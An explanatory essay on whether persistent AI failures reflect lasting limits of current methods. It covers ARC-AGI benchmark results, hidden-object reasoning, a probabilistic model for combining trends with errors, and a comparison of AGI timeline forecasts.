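PaLM still failed the addition trap, one of four tasks on which performance kept getting worse as models grew. But when Wei and colleagues put a single solved example in the prompt, the decline on all four tasks stopped or reversed at the largest size. Having the model write out its reasoning also helped on most tasks. These improvements suggest that the model often had the ability but was doing the wrong task. Even with this help, the largest model was still close to chance or no better than the smallest on several tasks.

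Scores can also rise with model size and then fall, as McKenzie and colleagues report for some tasks. They conclude that scaling trends are less reliable than researchers had thought, which gives both optimists and critics reason to be cautious about extrapolating from them.

Larger models still do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115, or 7.7%, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the large ones 41.5%. Some of that gap is probably luck, since the researchers chose problems on which the small models had done better. According to the title, requiring short answers can reverse the ranking. If so, the large models did worse partly because of how they answered.

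### ARC-AGI-2 and the flat line at zero

The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The system has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. People usually find the puzzles easy.

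The best early score on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, was about 4%, from an early version of OpenAI's o3. Older GPT models scored at or near zero. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 95.0%. The early results had looked for a while like good evidence of a limit, and sceptics had pointed out that a chart of the GPT models' scores would be almost a flat line.

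AI systems can improve steadily while their benchmark scores stay at zero. A score of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which are 456 times as high. Going from 4% to 95% in 18 months means the odds doubled about every two months. If they had already been doubling at that pace, the best system a year before the launch would have solved about one puzzle in 1,500. It would almost certainly have scored zero on a test with a hundred puzzles.

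The designers also meant the test to be hard for 2025 systems, so low scores at launch were to be expected. A better way to check whether a limit lasts would be to choose a task on which models score well above zero and well below the maximum, then see whether several later generations fail to improve.

Scaling alone probably didn't end the run of near-zero scores. The systems that scored clearly above zero by spring 2025, such as o1-pro and o3, were reasoning models. Developers may also have trained later models on similar puzzles, so the 95% could partly reflect that training. Chollet regarded a high score on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of some progress towards AGI, and had never presented the benchmark as a test for it.

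### ARC-AGI-3 and its two test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. A system gets no instructions and must play to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People could solve every game. The change worked like an altered-item test of the whole benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI, but its preview version scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

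| Date in 2026 | System | Test set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch results, as revised in April | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Verified by ARC Prize | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The failure therefore continued after the format changed, but only briefly. The last two results come from the same model on the same day, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Standard set-up uses the same surrounding software for every company's model. The Provider Adapter set-up lets the model use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the text it can draw on at any moment. In a long game, the record of past moves may outgrow the context, so software has to select what to keep.

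The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, because a company's own software could give its model an advantage, but 99.9% is better evidence of what a complete system can do. By Firestone's distinction, most of Astra's failures in the Standard set-up were failures of performance, because the same network succeeded with better support. A critic could reply that a model that needs added software to keep track of a game lacks part of the ability. The foundation did not claim that either score showed that Astra was an AGI.

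### Hidden objects as a candidate for a lasting limit

Among the errors in physical and psychological reasoning, losing track of hidden objects in video comes closest to meeting the criteria for a lasting limit. Models made this error on both *IntPhys* and the new scenes of *IntPhys 2*, and people rarely make it. But nobody has demonstrated the mechanism, and a lack of visual data can't be the whole cause, since models trained on video make the error too.

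The flat scores on *IntPhys 2*, like those on ARC-AGI-2, may hide slow progress from a very low level, because a system that understands nothing already scores 50%. Results for systems from late 2026 would be better evidence of whether the limit is lasting than the long record of failure is.

### Who is right when a new method repairs the error?

After an error is fixed, each side tends to claim that it was right. Whether it was right depends on what it had predicted, for example that scaling alone would not fix the error, or that AI would be able to do the task by a certain date.

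| What happens | "Scaling alone won't fix it" | "AI will do it by that date" |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model succeeds in time | Wrong | Right |
| A new method succeeds in time | Right | Right |
| A new method succeeds too late | Right | Wrong |

The fix for step-by-step problems belongs in the middle row, and ARC-AGI-2 probably does too. Critics were right that the older models needed more than added size, and people who extended the benchmark trend were also right to expect continued progress.

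ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify because Marcus and Alexander defined a new paradigm differently. Marcus thought adding a symbolic memory was enough, whereas Alexander did not count changes that only let a model handle more than short texts, such as sensors or a larger attention window (the amount of text it can consider at once). Software that manages a model's context resembles both kinds of change. Marcus accepted Alexander's bets, but someone would have to rule on cases like this one. Marcus also acknowledged that he could be right about the need for a new paradigm and wrong about which one.

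*New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason to expect that many errors will be fixed in time. AI companies have little reason to risk an untried method while scaling up the current one still works. If scaling stopped working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had. Scaling would then resume from where it had stalled, and the benchmark trend would hardly show the interruption.

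His own list of landmark discoveries shows that the wait can be much longer. It has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, although chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024) are only two years apart. Companies now have far more researchers and computing power, so another 43-year gap seems unlikely. But a quick repair still requires a proposal that works, and training on video, the obvious proposal for hidden objects, was not enough in 2025.

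## How should trends and errors be weighed for a forecast 10 to 20 years ahead?

To combine trends and errors, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that an error reflects a lasting limit of the present AI method, how soon a new method might remove that limit, and how soon the trend would reach the ability if there were no limit. The numbers used for these estimates are illustrations to show how the forecast depends on each one, and anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it.

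### How much a long-lasting error counts

Call an error class fixable if the present method will eventually get rid of it, and suppose that half of all fixable classes disappear every *h* years. A fixable class then has a chance of 2<sup>−*n*/*h*</sup> of lasting *n* years, whereas a class that comes from a lasting limit is certain to last that long. An error that has lasted *n* years therefore favours a lasting limit by

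2<sup>*n*/*h*</sup> to 1

If *h* is one year, a new error is not evidence for or against a lasting limit, but an error that has lasted five years favours one by 32 to 1.

Turning this ratio into a probability requires a starting estimate. If one error class in ten comes from a lasting limit, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 32 gives odds of 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%.

| Years the error has lasted | Chance of a lasting limit if *h* = 1 | Chance of a lasting limit if *h* = 3 |
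|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 15% |
| 5 | 78% | 26% |
| 7 | 93% | 36% |

The 15 questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 first failed give a rough idea of *h*. About two years later, a newer GPT-3 still failed roughly 30% of them, which corresponds to a half-life of a little over a year. But a class of errors lasts longer than the failure on a single question, since critics could still easily find new errors of the same kinds. The column for three years may therefore be more realistic.

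Some fixable classes of error are harder to fix than others. Suppose half of them have a half-life of one year and the other half five years. After five years, about 27% of all fixable classes would remain, nearly all of them from the harder half. A class's survival for five years would then favour a lasting limit over a fixable error by less than 4 to 1, compared with 32 to 1 if every fixable class had a half-life of one year.

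How critics choose examples matters as much. If they follow 50 fixable error classes with a half-life of one year, one or two will last five years by chance on average, and the probability that at least one does is 80%. Finding at least one error that has lasted five years is therefore almost as likely without a lasting limit as with one, and favours a limit by only 1.25 to 1. The 32 to 1 ratio applies only to an error class that someone picked before knowing how long it would last.

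Losing track of hidden objects in video comes fairly close to meeting that condition. Researchers had built *IntPhys* around principles such as object permanence by 2018, and most models still failed its successor seven years later. In the table, the chance of a lasting limit is 93% or 36%, depending on the half-life. Some selection bias remains, because this error stands out among physical errors partly for having lasted so long.

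### How soon a new method might arrive

A lasting limit applies to one method, so a forecast for 2036 or 2046 depends on whether researchers find a method without that limit. If method changes that remove a given limit arrive at random, once every *W* years on average, the chance that none arrives within *T* years is *e*<sup>−*T*/*W*</sup>. With *W* = 7, the chance is 24% for 10 years and 6% for 20.

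Recent history makes seven years a plausible average wait for a change that removes a given limit. Modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024) arrived a little under five years apart on average. If two in three such changes removed the limit, the average wait would be seven years. If we start from the multi-layer perceptron (1967) instead, the average gap is about 14 years and the wait is about 21 years.

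| Average wait | No new method within 10 years | No new method within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 6% | 0.3% |
| 7 years | 24% | 6% |
| 21 years | 62% | 39% |

A forecaster who finds the three rows equally likely should average them, which gives a 31% chance of a 10-year wait and a 15% chance of a 20-year wait. Uncertainty about the rate makes the 20-year wait more than twice as likely as it would be if the forecaster were sure of the middle row.

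Seven years would be too long if AI speeds up the search for new methods. Cotra notes that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the report rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out the benefit of faster researchers, because progress has already roughly doubled. But a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may also show their advantage only in very large training runs, in which case progress on methods would slow once those runs stopped growing. And METR measured a faster rise in scores, which doesn't necessarily mean that new methods are being found faster.

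An average wait of seven years for a fix would be too short for a limit that has already persisted through several changes of method. Models still lost track of hidden objects in 2025, after researchers had introduced training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and training on large amounts of video, so the fix wasn't among the first things they tried. A new method also takes time to develop into a working product. If that adds two years to the seven-year average wait, the chance of still having no usable fix is 32% rather than 24% after 10 years, and 8% rather than 6% after 20.

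### Combining the two forecasts

Let *F* be the probability that AI will have an ability by a certain date if the trend continues and no lasting limit stands in the way, and let *L* be the probability that there is such a limit. If there is one, AI needs both continued progress and a new method. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

*P* = (1 − *L*) × *F* + *L* × *F* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*T*/*W*</sup>)

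Suppose the trend alone gives an 80% chance by 2036, and 90% by 2046, of a camera system that can keep track of everything in a busy kitchen, including what is in the cupboards. A trend line that crosses the required level in 2033, give or take four years, would give nearly 80% for 2036. If there is also a 50% chance of a lasting limit, which would take an average of seven years to overcome, the combined forecast is 70% for 2036 and 87% for 2046.

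| What changes | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*L* = 50%, *W* = 7 years, *F* = 80% and 90%) | 70% | 87% |
| Chance of a lasting limit is 10% | 78% | 89% |
| Chance of a lasting limit is 90% | 63% | 85% |
| Average wait is 3.5 years | 78% | 90% |
| Average wait is 21 years | 55% | 73% |
| Chance of a limit is 90% and the wait is 21 years | 35% | 59% |
| Trend forecast is only 40% and 60% | 35% | 58% |

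The trend forecast, *F*, has the most direct effect, since halving it halves the result. Raising the chance that the error is a lasting limit from 10% to 90% lowers the forecast for 2046 by only four percentage points, because a new method will probably have arrived by then. That chance matters much more if new methods are also rare, and it matters more at short range. For a forecast three years ahead, a 90% chance of a limit and a seven-year wait for a new method would cut the trend forecast by 59%. A list of current errors is therefore much more useful for predicting 2029 than 2046.

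Many abilities depend on more than one thing that AI currently does badly. If the kitchen system faced five independent limits, each with a 50% chance of being real and a seven-year wait, the forecast would fall to 42% for 2036 and 78% for 2046. Someone forecasting a whole occupation should expect several such limits, although one new method might remove more than one.

The formula can also count the same doubt twice. METR's trend rose partly because developers kept changing their methods, so extending it already assumes that they will continue. If a benchmark includes tasks that the limit blocks, its trend already reflects how quickly developers overcame past limits, so applying the formula would make the forecast too pessimistic. The formula works best when the trend comes from tasks that the limit doesn't affect.

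Since most of the inputs are guesses, it helps to decide beforehand what evidence would change them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that government planners revise long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. For the kitchen system, if a model from late 2026 scored nearly as well as people on *IntPhys 2*, the chance of a lasting limit would fall to near zero and the 2036 forecast would rise from 70% to almost 80%.

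### Reasoning from the brain

Some tasks have no trend to extend because AI systems still score near zero on them. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) proposes a third kind of evidence for these tasks: what the human brain achieves with its resources, how much training data is available for the task, and how many resources it takes to check whether an attempt succeeded. Erdil still prefers extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level.

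His case against relying on present abilities is mostly historical. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do, with no entry for answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Three years earlier, Frey and Osborne had argued in an influential economics paper that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. These failures are hand-picked, but they concern the relevant time horizon. Critics who infer AI's future limits from its present ones risk the same mistake.

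Erdil's main recent example is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from a finding that language models could affect about 20% of work, measured by wages, and assumed that automating 23% of this would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of work. A 15% fall in costs there raises productivity in that work by about 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for a slightly better language model, but it leaves out every task that AI can't do yet, and he expects those tasks to supply most of the gains.

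To estimate when AI will be able to do such tasks, Erdil lists resources that should be enough for a neural network to match a person, because they are enough for a brain. He measures computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

1. 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to run it.
2. 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train it, which is what a brain running at that rate uses in a billion seconds, or about 30 years.
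3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to contain it, which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP.
4. As much data as a person takes in during a lifetime.

In 2025, Erdil considered all of these available for most tasks except the algorithm. He assumed that humanity had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP so far, that the total would grow a thousandfold by 2030, and that the algorithm was equally likely to be found in each further power of ten up to 10<sup>45</sup>. A thousandfold increase covers 3 of the 15 powers of ten between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by 2030. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup> gives 16%. Erdil halved the 20% in case the model was wrong, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true chance was significantly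 higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power than a brain does.

Extending his calculation to 2040 shows how much it depends on spending. If total computing grew another thousandfold every five years, the chance before halving would reach 60% by then. If spending stopped growing in 2030 and the same money bought 40% more computing each year, the chance before halving would be a little over 30%.

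The weakest part is the estimate of how much computation the search will take. The figure of 10<sup>45</sup> is an upper bound on the useful computation that evolution could have done, so it is a poor guide to how much researchers need. Researchers may need far less, because they understand some of what they try. But most of the world's AI computing goes into training and running existing models, not into looking for new algorithms. Erdil treats every power of ten as equally likely, and presents this as an admission of ignorance.

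### Testing the argument on physical skills

Erdil also used this reasoning to predict the order in which AI will gain abilities. People have efficient algorithms for perception and movement because evolution refined them over a very long time, but it gave people no comparable talent for science. He therefore expected AI to automate scientific reasoning before physical skills. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. His prediction conflicted with an influential 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which treated a job's need for scientific skills as a sign that it would resist automation by language models.

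So far the order has held, with AI advancing in mathematics before physical work. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is a blogger's summary, but AI had already solved other problems that had been open for decades. The same month, none of nine leading models could get any laundry into a washing machine. In September, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*).

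Mathematics is unusually favourable for AI, however, because a computer can check a proof. Models are still weak at rating philosophical arguments and designing AI evaluations. Evolution didn't prepare people for either task, so a lack of evolved human skill isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. How hard it is to get feedback, which Erdil also counts as a factor, seems to matter at least as much.

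Feedback on physical tasks is slow and expensive. In the real-robot tests that Playground describes, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs roughly $11.50. A million attempts would take one robot almost six years and cost $11.5 million, whereas a computer can test a million short programs in hours. Simulated attempts are cheaper but leave out some of the friction, slipping and bending that make grasping difficult.

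The amount of available data also differs between tasks. Written stories about beliefs and intentions are plentiful, and by 2023 GPT-4 matched adults on most written tests of psychological reasoning, even though people probably have evolved skills for understanding each other. Recordings of what hands feel and do are scarce. The 1,800 demonstrations in RoboDojo total 17.9 hours, while a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.

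Erdil's reasoning suggests that failures at grasping reflect a delay rather than a lasting limit, because developers can pay for more data and more attempts. The recent rapid progress in robot control is consistent with this. A missing algorithm is a more likely explanation for failures with hidden objects, because models trained on video fail too. A forecaster could reasonably use a lower *L* for grasping than for hidden objects, even though robots currently fail at both kinds of task.

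### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they predict different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
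| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Marcus, September 2026 | AI is superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | Seriously doubts it |

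The earliest dates come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project. The first event in the table is the arrival of what they call a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system doesn't need to handle physical objects, so errors in physical reasoning hardly affect when it will arrive. It does need research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying.

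Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations, from measures such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does and how much faster employees say they work, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their own model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. These results aren't independent, since they rely heavily on data about one company over the same months. The runs they kept are also a small, unusual part of the model's output. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

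AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

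After METR's report, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Strong new evidence can justify a change of that size, although the group had to take much of METR's evidence on trust. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast when more than half of its members would accept that AGI exists. The definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median year of 2050 is conditional on this happening before 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so its unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

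Forecasts in the 2023 survey depended heavily on the question's wording. The median date for full automation of jobs was 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform people at every task, even though such machines would be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues point out that automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, and that a question's framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, has a newer median of 2042.

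Marcus gives no year of his own in his recent articles. In September, he wrote that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024, some of which ordinary people could meet. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, defines AGI as flexible, robust competence in unfamiliar situations and rejects definitions based on benchmark scores or economic value. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that AGI already exists, but he was thinking of an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Marcus and Huang could therefore agree on everything current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

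People who expected faster progress have made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as most of what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. This is a reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but a test over 18 months can't show by how much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years and none is especially reliable.

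The weighing method helps show where forecasters disagree. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a lasting limit stands between current systems and AI that can do all office work, and expects to wait seven years for a new method. Even if they are certain about the trend, the highest probability they can give for such AI is 23% by the end of 2027 and 95% by 2046. Belief in a lasting limit is a good reason to reject the AI Futures Project's dates, but it alone can't explain the panel's 40% for 2050. To get a figure that low, a forecaster also has to expect slower trends, a much longer wait for new methods, several separate limits, or a long delay before experts agree that AGI has arrived.
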